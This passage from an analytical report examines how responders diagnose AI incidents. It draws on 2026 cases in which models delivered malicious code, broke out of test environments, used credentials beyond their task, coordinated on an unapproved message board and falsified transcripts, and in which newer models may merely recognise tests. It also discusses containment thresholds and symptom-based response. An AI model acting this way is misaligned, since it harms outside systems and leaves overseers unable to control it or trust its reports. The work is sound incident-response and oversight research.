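The second effect makes it hard to tell whether newer models have improved. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. But the newer models were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs while working. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said in 45% of its answers that its conduct was being tested.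 The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the 2% figure could also understate how often Mythos 5 suspected a test.

Anthropic studied the same incident and published its findings on the same day as AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty. AISI and Anthropic reached similar conclusions, but they had discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations.

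XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being evaluated. eWeek reports that severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulations fell from roughly 80% of runs for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Mythos 5.1. In AISI's scenarios, attempts to deliver malicious code almost disappeared. The two organisations used different scenarios and counted different actions, so their results need not match, but a reader who saw only AISI's might think the problem was solved.

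### Rebuilding an incident from public reports

AISI had the full transcript of its incident, but outsiders often have only a news story or a company's blog post. Wang and colleagues examined how much they could reconstruct from such material. They had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected. Two more contradicted their sources. In one of these two, a headline said that an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster had investigated and blamed human error.

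The team then built 108 reconstructions, nearly all with a matching version that lacked the suspected cause. It reports that 89% of the reconstructions reproduced the harm, but it counted a reconstruction as a success if any model caused the harm even once. The figure also includes later rounds, in which the team used older models or adjusted the set-up. In the main runs, with five current models, 51 reconstructions produced no harm, and only 32 showed a statistically clear effect of the suspected cause.

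Twelve of the reconstructions never reproduced the harm. Seven of these involved destructive commands or cloud systems, and the public reports gave the harmful command but little of the session before it. In three others, an agent had left the bounds of a model evaluation by taking a step its task did not call for. Those three are the closest to loss of control, so replays from public information may be least useful for the incidents that are most important to diagnose.

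Details missing from an incident report can change whether a reconstruction reproduces the harm. Eleven of the 51 reconstructions that failed in the main runs needed a product detail, such as whether the product displayed images in the agent's replies. When a different AI model independently rebuilt 11 incidents from the same records, the two versions agreed in only six cases on whether the harm recurred. A failed reconstruction therefore does not rule out the model as the cause. If the harm does recur, the suspected cause can produce it, but the original incident may have had another cause.

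Wang and colleagues could recreate only the beginning of the Hugging Face incident. They ran 70 agents and gave half of them a task they could not finish. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for help. When it listed a read-only server, none of the 70 posted. This suggests agents may need little encouragement to start using an unplanned message board. But the agents ran on an Anthropic model, not OpenAI's, and an offline test could not reproduce the break-out, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems.

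### Evidence split between teams

OpenAI acknowledges that the behaviour of agents does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The company says that understanding it can take specialists in security, safety, alignment and post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The early alerts looked like problems for a security team. The message board contained more information about what the agents were trying to do, but the leaders of the July response did not know it existed.

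The split is therefore documented, though the evidence for OpenAI's case comes mostly from OpenAI. AISI's incident is a less harmful example. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. AISI did not publish an explanation of the model's behaviour until late October, but containment could not wait that long and did not need to.

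Other organisations hold some of the evidence. OpenAI learned only on 3 August that one of its models had also taken unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests (OpenAI, 2026). AISI suspects that Mythos 5's training favoured completing tasks over respecting limits, but it lacks the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

OpenAI's planned escalation rules are triggered by what an agent does, so staff can apply them before they know why it acted. The triggers include trying to get round a boundary, coordinating with other agents or runs without authorisation, and circumventing another organisation's security. The plan also covers which teams must take part and who decides on steps such as isolating systems or notifying outsiders.

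Under such rules, the message board should have triggered an escalation in May, regardless of what the team that noticed it thought it was. But someone still has to recognise a few odd files as coordination. OpenAI was still developing the triggers when it described them in August.

### Do reporting deadlines fix a label?

A reporting deadline could make a company commit to a diagnosis before it has the evidence. The main rules leave some room to change it:

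- **California.** SB 53, as signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. The report includes a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. A developer that learns more may file an amended report.
- **New York.** The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours.
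- **European Union.** Companies that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The European schedule gives a company regular occasions to reconsider its diagnosis, while in California the company has to decide for itself that an amendment is worthwhile.

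A developer may also need a diagnosis to know whether it has to report an incident. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. Whether the falsified transcripts meet that description depends partly on whom the agents were trying to deceive.

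If the 15-day reporting period began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the attack, it ended on 4 August. Wijk and colleagues published their findings about the agents' motives on 26 August. A company that believed its agents had merely cheated on a test might have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report, and no later deadline would then prompt it to reconsider.

The incidents of 2026 are evidence that a rushed investigation can miss things. They are weaker evidence that an early report's label sticks, though that is plausible. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. That search missed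 a fourth incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe.

The early public explanations were also incomplete. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the models' internet access in its three incidents to a misconfiguration. That was correct, but it did not explain why the models attacked what they found there. OpenAI's notice of 4 August similarly emphasised the test set-up. AISI was more cautious, saying that it did not yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

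Anthropic's position on the AISI incident changed. Its first statement, as Axios reported it, called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate agents safely. By October, the company was describing serious misconduct by its own model. But Anthropic knew that AISI was preparing its own account, so it would have been difficult to keep talking only about evaluation methods. A company that investigates itself in private is under less pressure to revise its explanation.

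### Who benefits from a label

"Misconfiguration" is a convenient diagnosis for a developer because it implies that changing a setting, perhaps at a contractor, would fix the problem, and it casts no doubt on the model. A dramatic story about an escape can also benefit a developer by advertising how capable its model is, though it may attract regulators.

Critics have different incentives. Campaigners for stricter laws and researchers seeking funds for safety work have a stronger case if an AI defied its makers than if a firewall was faulty. Reporters may also prefer the story of a defiant AI. The headline about the Swedish television show, for example, blamed an AI agent for a human mistake.

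Testers, like the companies whose models were involved, have an interest in which diagnosis is accepted. AISI had enabled internet access without telling the agents explicitly what they could use it for, and OpenAI notes that AISI identified this as a possible contributing cause. Blaming the model's motivated reasoning draws attention away from that omission, while blaming the instructions helps the companies. AISI did not hide its part, and The Record quotes it as urging people to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance".

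These groups clearly stand to gain from certain diagnoses, but there is little evidence of how much this has influenced any particular one. Statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as AISI's admission about its instructions and Anthropic's criticism of Mythos 5, are more credible. Claims that newer models behave better because of improved training need more scrutiny, because they help developers sell those models and because AISI's tests could not rule out that the models had only become better at recognising when they are being tested.

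## What can responders do before the cause is known?

Some steps help whatever caused the incident. Others are right for one cause but harmful for another, so before taking them responders need some idea of how likely each cause is and how much harm a mistake would do.

### One cyberattack, three responses

RAND put officials and analysts in this position in a two-hour crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025, each with different players. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which advises the president in a crisis. In the first turn, they learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, similar attacks were under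 way around the world, and the government could not tell who was responsible.

Fifty people took part. Seven were current or former government principals, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between runs. Everyone in the fourth had government experience, compared with one of the 12 players in the third.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread. The United States would struggle to mobilise against China while asking for its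 help. Wrongly blaming China first would also be hard to undo, because China would have little reason to open its networks to a country that had just built up forces against it.

The players therefore looked for no-regret actions, meaning steps worth taking whichever explanation proves true. They named three: strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These were opinions from a discussion, and nobody tested them. A no-regret action can have drawbacks, but its benefits must outweigh them under every explanation. Drawing up a plan easily meets this standard, but isolating a data centre might not if hospitals depend on it and the problem is elsewhere. Players in every run doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown, and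 they wanted to know which systems it could switch off separately.

The exercise did not test lock-in, because the organisers told the players at the start of the second turn, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. A group that had blamed China therefore had no chance to explain away ambiguous evidence or to show that it could change its mind unaided. A test of lock-in would give players clues that increasingly contradict their first explanation, and would record when they switch to another.

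The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference. The institute reported the questions the teams struggled with, but not which explanations they favoured or whether they changed their minds. One attendee said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events.

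Responders without a plan can use up the time they have to act by arguing about the diagnosis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed triggers for declaring a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

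### Stopping quickly, restarting slowly

Gruetzemacher's framework calls for circuit breakers against accidents and lasting measures against adversaries, which raises the same problem for AI itself. Gruetzemacher concedes that the framework does not explain how to tell the two apart at the start. It even includes a kind of accident that looks like an attack, in which AI systems embedded in several industries coordinate without intending to.

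In the mildest of Gruetzemacher's three classes of incident, a company can respond before it knows the cause by combining the measures for an adversary with those for an accident. The measures against an adversary include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. Those for an accident include automatic kill switches and checkpoints where a human has to approve the next step. The two sets conflict mainly over when to lift them. A team that cannot tell which kind of incident it has could stop the system as quickly as a circuit breaker would, then keep it stopped as if it were facing an adversary. If the cause turns out to be an accident, some of the downtime will have been unnecessary, which costs little for a test run but a great deal for a payments network. Restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis, as Gruetzemacher suggests, would reduce that cost.

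The approach fails for the most severe class, where measures include shutting down power supplies. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable there because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

### Attacks that were not what they seemed

In February 1998, intruders spent more than three weeks breaking into unclassified US military computers while the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq. The investigation was called Solar Sunrise. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, deputy defence secretary John Hamre told President Clinton early on that the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), a memo to its field offices, attributed the concern to the scale and timing of the intrusions. The intruders were two 16-year-olds in California.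 According to a record quoted by the National Security Archive, they were working "under the direction of a teenage hacker from Israel".

Officials had changed their minds before they had proof. In *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's news service, Hamre recalled that after about a week they thought it was "probably hackers". They were not sure, because part of the trail led overseas. That did little to show who was responsible, since a foreign teenager and a foreign government would both leave such a trail. The timing was better evidence for Iraq, because teenagers might have struck in any month, but it justified no more than a suspicion. Fixing the flaw that let the intruders in made sense whoever they were, while retaliating against Iraq would have been a disaster.

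A false attribution in Illinois lasted longer. On 10 November 2011, a state fusion centre, where local and federal agencies share intelligence, reported that somebody using a Russian internet address had broken into a water district's control system and switched it on and off until a pump burned out. ICS-CERT, the federal emergency team for industrial control systems, heard about this six days later. The *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (ICS-CERT, 2011) says the team found nothing to support the story when it first looked at a log file. The team then visited the site with the FBI. In its December newsletter, ICS-CERT (2011) reported that it had accounted for all the foreign traffic, and that an independent inspector blamed the pump failure on physical and mechanical problems that had developed over time.

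The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012) reported that the suspected Russian hacker was a utility employee who had logged in legitimately during a family holiday. He was in Russia at the time, and according to NBC Bay Area he said that a phone call to him would have defused the situation. For a small water district in Illinois, a login from Russia is good evidence of an intruder if nobody who works there is in Russia. Once investigators know that the employee is there, they would expect his legitimate logins to come from a Russian address too, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.

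RFE/RL, citing a Senate investigation, reports that the fusion centre and an intelligence office in the Department of Homeland Security kept spreading the story after the FBI had found it baseless. If the FBI's finding had reached them, this was lock-in. MuckRock's *The other Russian cyberattack that never happened* compares the incident with a later false alarm, a report of a Russian attack on a US power grid.

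### The outages of November 2026

People now suspect AI, as well as foreign governments, when major systems fail. In the week to 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's email, US air traffic, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and an internal network of the National Security Agency. Coleman (2026), in *The White House Said It Was Not AI Before Anyone Had Checked*, listed several of them alongside the attack on Hugging Face and recalled earlier warnings about "rogue agent events".

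The companies and the government found no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the causes the companies gave. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started installing in the summer, and said that "AI / agents" were not responsible. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug, and Apple cited a faulty internal update.

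AI did play an indirect part in at least one outage. AI tools had been finding security flaws faster than before, and organisations were hurrying to patch them. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that such patching had brought down the National Security Agency's network. In a Wall Street Journal article, *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, McMillan (2026) described how hard it had become to tell security threats from the updates meant to fix them. So "AI caused the outages" could mean that an AI was out of control, that hackers were using AI, or that engineers were rushing to repair flaws AI had found. There was evidence only for the last. The rushed patching also casts doubt on one of the RAND players' no-regret actions, because strengthening cyberdefences in a hurry can cause outages.

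The suspicion caused problems even though nobody shut down an AI system over it. Tangermann's *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (2026) reports panic buying. Political Wire's *Cascade of Outages Triggers Conspiracy Theories* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal on a wave of unproven theories about cyberattacks and complaints from people close to President Trump that the official response was halting. McMillan reports that a friend of Salesforce's security chief asked whether she needed to change all her passwords.

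Coleman's headline is reasonable, though, because officials can also rule out an explanation too early. Later that month, news emerged of a real cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system. Anyone who had concluded from the outages that such alarms are always false would have been wrong within days.

### How likely does loss of control have to be?

On 17 November the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said with "98 percent certainty" that the outages were not a cyberattack. Whether responders can ignore the remaining 2% chance of an attack depends on what they could do about it and what the downsides would be.

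Take a team deciding whether to contain an AI system. Let p be the probability of loss of control, C the cost of containing the system needlessly, and L the loss that containment would avert if the system really were out of control, after subtracting what containment costs in that case. If the team contains the system, it regrets doing so with probability 1 − p, for an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. If it waits, the expected loss is p × L. Containment is the better choice when

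p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L).

If C is 1 and L is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The rule for pausing a single agent, p > C / H, is equivalent, because H is the whole damage and L is H minus C.

The threshold is easier to use as odds: the team should contain the system once the odds against loss of control fall below L to C, which is 20 to 1 here. Suppose the odds start at 60 to 1 against, and the team then finds a clue that is four times as probable under loss of control as under the alternatives. The odds fall to 15 to 1, so the team should act, even though it still thinks there is about a 94% chance that control has not been lost. By the same rule, a precaution against a cyberattack with a probability of 2% is worthwhile if L is more than 49 times C.

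This result assumes that containment works. If it succeeds only half the time and is just as disruptive, L falls from 20 to roughly 10, and the threshold rises to about 9%. The result also assumes that the team has to choose now. In Illinois, a phone call would have settled the matter before anyone had to do anything drastic, and a check that quick should come before any disruptive step. Waiting for better evidence is more dangerous when the damage grows quickly. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of secrets in the hours between the alarm and the first attempts to stop them.

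C must also include the trust lost through false alarms, which could be considerable. If a team acted whenever the probability was exactly at the threshold, 20 out of 21 containments would be unnecessary.

The formula is least useful for the worst outcomes. If L is 10,000 times C, the threshold is about 0.01%, and nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.01% from one of 0.1%. A team that applied the rule literally would have to act on almost any rumour. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone shuts down critical infrastructure, because a shutdown would probably harm billions of people. That harm is a reason to make C enormous too, which raises the threshold. But Gruetzemacher accepts that such confidence may not be available quickly, so the people deciding could still be well short of it when time runs out.

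### When containment does lasting damage

A pause does more harm the longer it lasts, but the team can end it when the cause becomes clear. Deleting a model or wiping a set of servers does all its harm immediately. The team should compare a drastic step with the best reversible one, not with doing nothing. Suppose a pause does 1 unit of harm if the threat is not real and averts 18 of 20 units if it is, while deletion does 10 units and averts all 20. Choosing deletion over the pause adds 9 units of harm in the first case and averts only 2 more in the second. The team should therefore pause at a 5% probability of a real threat, but delete only above 9 / (9 + 2), or 82%.

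Containment can also destroy evidence, whether or not it was needed. Counting that loss as E in both cases raises the threshold to (C + E) / (C + L). With E at 1, the threshold doubles to 9.5%. OpenAI's rebuild on 5 and 6 July removed the agents' message board from the working server, but OpenAI had copied the storage first. Such a copy keeps E small, provided that somebody reads it. If agents are altering their own transcripts, though, evidence also disappears while the team waits, which is a reason to act sooner.

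A step that could provoke another state changes the calculation most. Suppose that cutting off foreign data centres carries a 2% chance of starting a conflict that would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 20, so C rises from 1 to 21 and the threshold from 4.8% to 51%. This assumes the other state would accept the step if an AI really were loose. If it would react just as badly in either case, the expected harm of 20 equals all the harm containment could avert, and no level of confidence justifies the step. Warning the other government beforehand might therefore lower the threshold more than further investigation would. Players in all four RAND runs wanted a back channel to China for this purpose.

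### Protecting functions without a diagnosis

Before 1979, most emergency procedures at nuclear plants required operators to identify the type of accident, such as a broken pipe, and then follow the instructions for it. A wrong diagnosis therefore led them to the wrong instructions. After Three Mile Island, where operators cut the emergency cooling because they had misread the situation, the industry added procedures that start from symptoms.

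These procedures protect a few vital functions. The version for Westinghouse reactors covers six, in order of priority: keeping the nuclear reaction shut down, cooling the core, carrying heat away through the steam generators, protecting the reactor vessel, keeping the containment building sealed, and holding the right amount of water in the system. Someone in the control room repeatedly works through a chart of readings for each function and rates that function by colour. If core cooling turns red, the crew leaves whatever procedure it is following and takes the steps that restore cooling, without needing to know why the core is getting hot.

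The procedures also limit what operators can do based on one reading. Operators may cut the emergency water only when several measurements agree, including one showing that the water in the reactor is safely below its boiling point, so a rising level in one tank would not be enough.

Operators still have to diagnose the problem, because the main procedures branch according to what seems to have gone wrong. The check on vital functions runs alongside these procedures in case the diagnosis is mistaken. The check makes a wrong diagnosis less dangerous but does not necessarily correct it. It is hard to measure how much the check has helped, because plants changed their displays, training and staffing in the same period.

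Gruetzemacher compares circuit breakers for AI with the automatic shutdown of a reactor. The comparison is apt but leaves out what can happen after the shutdown. At Three Mile Island, the automatic shutdown worked within seconds, but the core melted anyway because it still needed cooling. An AI incident can also continue after the first shutdown. For example, the agents that took over OpenAI's package server on 19 July used keys that earlier agents had left behind.

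### An equivalent for AI

No developer or government has settled on a list of vital functions for AI incidents. One might look like this:

| Function to protect | Warning sign | First step, whatever the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to stop the system | Activity continues after a stop command | Cut power or network access to the machine, then check that the activity has ended |
| The boundary of the test environment | A connection to an address nobody approved | Block the route for every run that can use it |
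| Control of credentials | Somebody or something uses a key it was not given | Suspend the key and look for others stored in the same place |
| The evidence | Gaps or edits in logs | Copy logs and storage to a machine the agents cannot reach |
| The responders' own messages | The suspected system could read the company's chat or email | Move to a separate channel |

The last row draws on one of the RAND runs, where players pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications.

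OpenAI's planned escalation triggers also start from symptoms, while China's official guidelines for AI emergencies do so only in part. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Responders can judge severity before they know the cause, but choosing a category such as model tampering already requires a diagnosis. The paper recommends that developers also commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. That would settle some arguments before an emergency, though responders cannot tell from a model's abilities what it is doing at a given time.

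Nuclear operators have advantages that AI responders lack. Physics determines what a reactor core needs, and adding water helps in most of the accidents operators fear. Few steps in an AI incident are as safe. Even an obvious step like suspending a stolen key alerts a human intruder, who may then wipe the logs. Reactors also do not adapt to the procedures. An AI system that was working against its overseers and knew the thresholds that trigger a response could stay just below them or alter the readings.

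Normal work can produce the symptoms too. Agents in a hacking evaluation are supposed to scan for weaknesses and try keys, so a rule that stopped every run that did this would make the evaluation impossible. The triggers have to distinguish attacks on the intended target from attacks on anything else, so someone has to write down the intended target before the run begins.

Symptoms are also a poor guide to when it is safe to restart, because a system that is switched off shows no warning signs whether or not the fault is fixed. Similarly, OpenAI's rebuilt server looked secure until testing resumed. To decide whether to restart, responders have to work out the cause by testing possible explanations against each other.

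## Do structured comparisons of explanations work?

Researchers have tested most of the methods that doctors and intelligence analysts have for comparing explanations, and the gains have usually been small. The clearest gain in medicine came from a list that already contained the right diagnosis. The best-known method in intelligence work has done little to improve accuracy.

### Stopping to think again

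The simplest method is the diagnostic time-out, in which a doctor pauses before acting on a diagnosis and asks what else could explain the symptoms. In 2011, Ely, Graber and Croskerry included this pause in a general checklist, one that applies to any patient. A later checklist, described in *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors*, has ten questions for spotting risky situations and begins with diagnoses the doctor must not miss.

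Deliberate reflection takes longer. The doctor writes down a first diagnosis, the findings that support it, those that contradict it, and those that should be present but aren't. The doctor then assumes this diagnosis is wrong, lists some alternatives, and does the same for each. Silvia Mamede and two colleagues tested reflection in 2008. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, cite that work as evidence that reflection may reduce errors, at least in difficult cases.

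Guided reflection looked like the most dependable of these methods in early trials, but a later experiment found no effect (*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*). Reminders to slow down have also disappointed. O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave medical professionals from Britain, Ireland and North America a mnemonic, SLOW, to use on cases designed to mislead them, but it made no difference to their accuracy. *Cardiac examination and the effect of dual-processing instruction in a cardiopulmonary simulator* reports three experiments in which trainees were learning to examine hearts. Telling them to combine first impressions with analysis did not raise the probability they gave to the correct diagnosis, although it may have protected the least experienced from a misleading suggestion.

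*10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* describes a positive result. In a study by Chew and colleagues, final-year students who had been taught about biases did better than others on five cases. But Chew's team had built common biases into the cases, so the lesson closely matched the test, and the study was not fully randomised.

Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled controlled experiments on tools that doctors could use at work. They found 29, with 2,732 participants, and removed three in which people had trained with the tool first, because results varied much less without them. In the remaining studies, the tools improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). At that size, the average person using a tool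 would do better than about 58% of people without one.

It is unclear who benefits most, or on which cases. Mamede's work suggests a larger benefit for difficult cases and the heart experiments suggest one for novices, but Staal and colleagues found no significant differences between subgroups. Difficult cases may benefit more partly because fast recognition is already accurate on many ordinary ones. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reports that radiologists could detect abnormalities in images with about 70% accuracy after 200 milliseconds.

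Nearly all of this evidence comes from written or simulated cases. *Diagnostic Reboot*, a proposal for a reasoning tool for hospital doctors, points out that data from real wards are lacking. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* found no strong evidence that warning doctors about risky situations and giving them tools to counter bias reduces errors.

### A list with the answer on it

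Ely and colleagues also proposed checklists for particular symptoms. A checklist for breathlessness, for example, lists its possible causes. Such a checklist gives doctors specific knowledge as well as a reminder to think. Kämmer's team designed an experiment to separate the effects of the two.

Researchers showed 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin six simulated patients who were short of breath, all played by the same actor. The students could order any of 30 tests. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group also had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The remaining students got the same instruction and a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list contained the correct diagnosis for three of the six patients, and the researchers warned these students that it might be incomplete.

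| | Control | Wrote down alternatives | List without the answer | List with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final diagnosis | 49% | 53% | 43% | 75% |
| Correct diagnosis among those the student wrote down | – | 69% | 66% | 89% |
| Average confidence (10 to 100) | 59 | 65 | 68 | 73 |
| Tests ordered | 24.1 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 23.1 |
| Time per patient | 2 min 59 s | 3 min 28 s | 4 min 20 s | 3 min 52 s |

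Asking students to think of alternatives did not reliably help, but giving them a list that included the correct answer helped a great deal, in easy cases as well as hard ones. Part of this gain may have come from turning an open question into a multiple-choice one. Students ordered about as many tests with the list as without it, so there was no sign of the needless testing that Ely and colleagues had worried checklists would cause. But students could order a test with one click and ordered most of the available tests either way, so the experiment could hardly have detected an increase or a decrease.

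Whether an incomplete list is worth using depends on how often it contains the answer. If that probability is q, the averages in the table give an accuracy of 0.75q + 0.43(1 − q), which exceeds the control group's 0.49 when q is above 0.06 / 0.32, or about 19%. The harm from a list that omits the answer is uncertain, though. After adjusting for the difficulty of the cases, Kämmer and colleagues estimated a loss of 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant but could have been as large as 15. If the loss were 15 points, and the gain from a list with the answer were their adjusted estimate of 23, the list would need to contain the answer about 40% of the time to improve accuracy.

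Students also became more confident when they had a list, by about 10 points after adjustment, whether or not the right diagnosis was on it. A response team that works through an official list, finds a match and feels reassured may then be less willing to change its diagnosis than a team that knows it is guessing.

Other trials of lists have had mixed results. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a review, describes two Canadian studies in which checklists improved diagnosis in cardiology, and another in which a symptom checklist did no better than usual care. *Diagnostic Errors* found that trainee surgeons with checklists made slightly fewer errors, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Software that generates a list for each patient helps a little. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* pooled five studies and found that doctors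 improved by 0.15 standard deviations after using it.

### Considering the opposite

In 1984, the psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston asked people to imagine how they would have responded if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way. People who did this were less inclined to discount evidence that conflicted with their views, according to Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. Showing people conflicting evidence before they began searching also made them search less for evidence that supported their views.

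Suppose a responder who favours misconfiguration finds the word "workaround" in an agent's log and dismisses it as loose wording. To consider the opposite, the responder imagines a log entry that attributed the problem to the network settings instead. If they would have accepted that entry at face value, they are judging the two explanations by different standards. The same exercise works for a colleague who is sure the agent has escaped and treats every ambiguous phrase as proof.

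This method is suited to correcting the bias that Nurek and colleagues measured in family doctors, who mostly underrated the evidence for the diagnosis they did not prefer. It takes seconds and needs no list. But it only helps people judge evidence they have noticed, and it cannot supply an explanation that nobody has thought of.

Debiasing training aims to make such habits last. Morewedge and colleagues (2015) used a video game that measured how much players looked for evidence confirming their first idea, explained this bias to them, and let them practise with personal feedback. According to Dhami's team, one session reduced the bias immediately, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

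Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether training affects decisions when nobody mentions bias, as at work. They gave 290 graduate students a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without telling them it was connected to their training. Students who had already had the training were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted the initial hypothesis. This is better evidence for the training than a test resembling it would be. However, the course timetable determined who trained before doing the case, and the students worked on paper with all the facts supplied, whereas responders often have to decide which facts to look for.

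### Heuer's matrix

The most elaborate of these methods comes from the CIA. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, argued that analysts tend to pick the likeliest answer by intuition and then check whether the evidence fits it. The trouble is that the same evidence often fits other answers equally well. Heuer's remedy, set out in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* and usually shortened to ACH, has eight steps:

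1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds. More than seven may be unmanageable, so a team would have to merge some of the nine for the 2:10 a.m. alert.
2. List the important evidence and assumptions, including anything that should be there but is missing.
3. Put the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation.
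4. Reword or merge explanations where necessary, and remove evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove that explanation. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few items that the conclusion depends on, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or somebody had faked them.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the winner.
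8. Write down what future observations would show that events are taking a different course.

For the 2:10 alert, a small version with invented evidence might look like this, where C means consistent and I means inconsistent:

| Evidence | Misconfiguration | Outside intruder | Agent knowingly exceeding its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The connection went to an unfamiliar server | C | C | C |
| The change log shows no recent edits to network settings | I | C | C |
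| The agent's final report does not mention the connection | C | C | I |
| Nothing in the agent's task called for an outside server | C | C | I |
| In five separate runs, the traffic coincided with the agent's tool calls | I | I | C |
| **Inconsistencies** | **2** | **1** | **2** |

The first row, the alert itself, doesn't help distinguish between the explanations, but someone considering only an intruder might have counted it as support for that explanation. Working across the rows is useful mainly because it helps people notice this kind of mistake.

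### Why counting can mislead

Heuer's rule almost certainly gives the wrong answer for this table. It makes the intruder the most likely explanation, but the last row is much stronger evidence than the two above it. An agent that had exceeded its scope might easily leave the connection out of its report, and it might have a use for an outside server that nobody had anticipated. An intruder's traffic, however, would hardly ever match the agent's tool calls in five separate runs. If each of the two weaker findings is 1.5 times as probable with an intruder as with the agent, the match is 50 times as probable with the agent, and the other rows favour neither explanation, then the evidence favours the agent by 50 / (1.5 × 1.5), or about 22 to 1.

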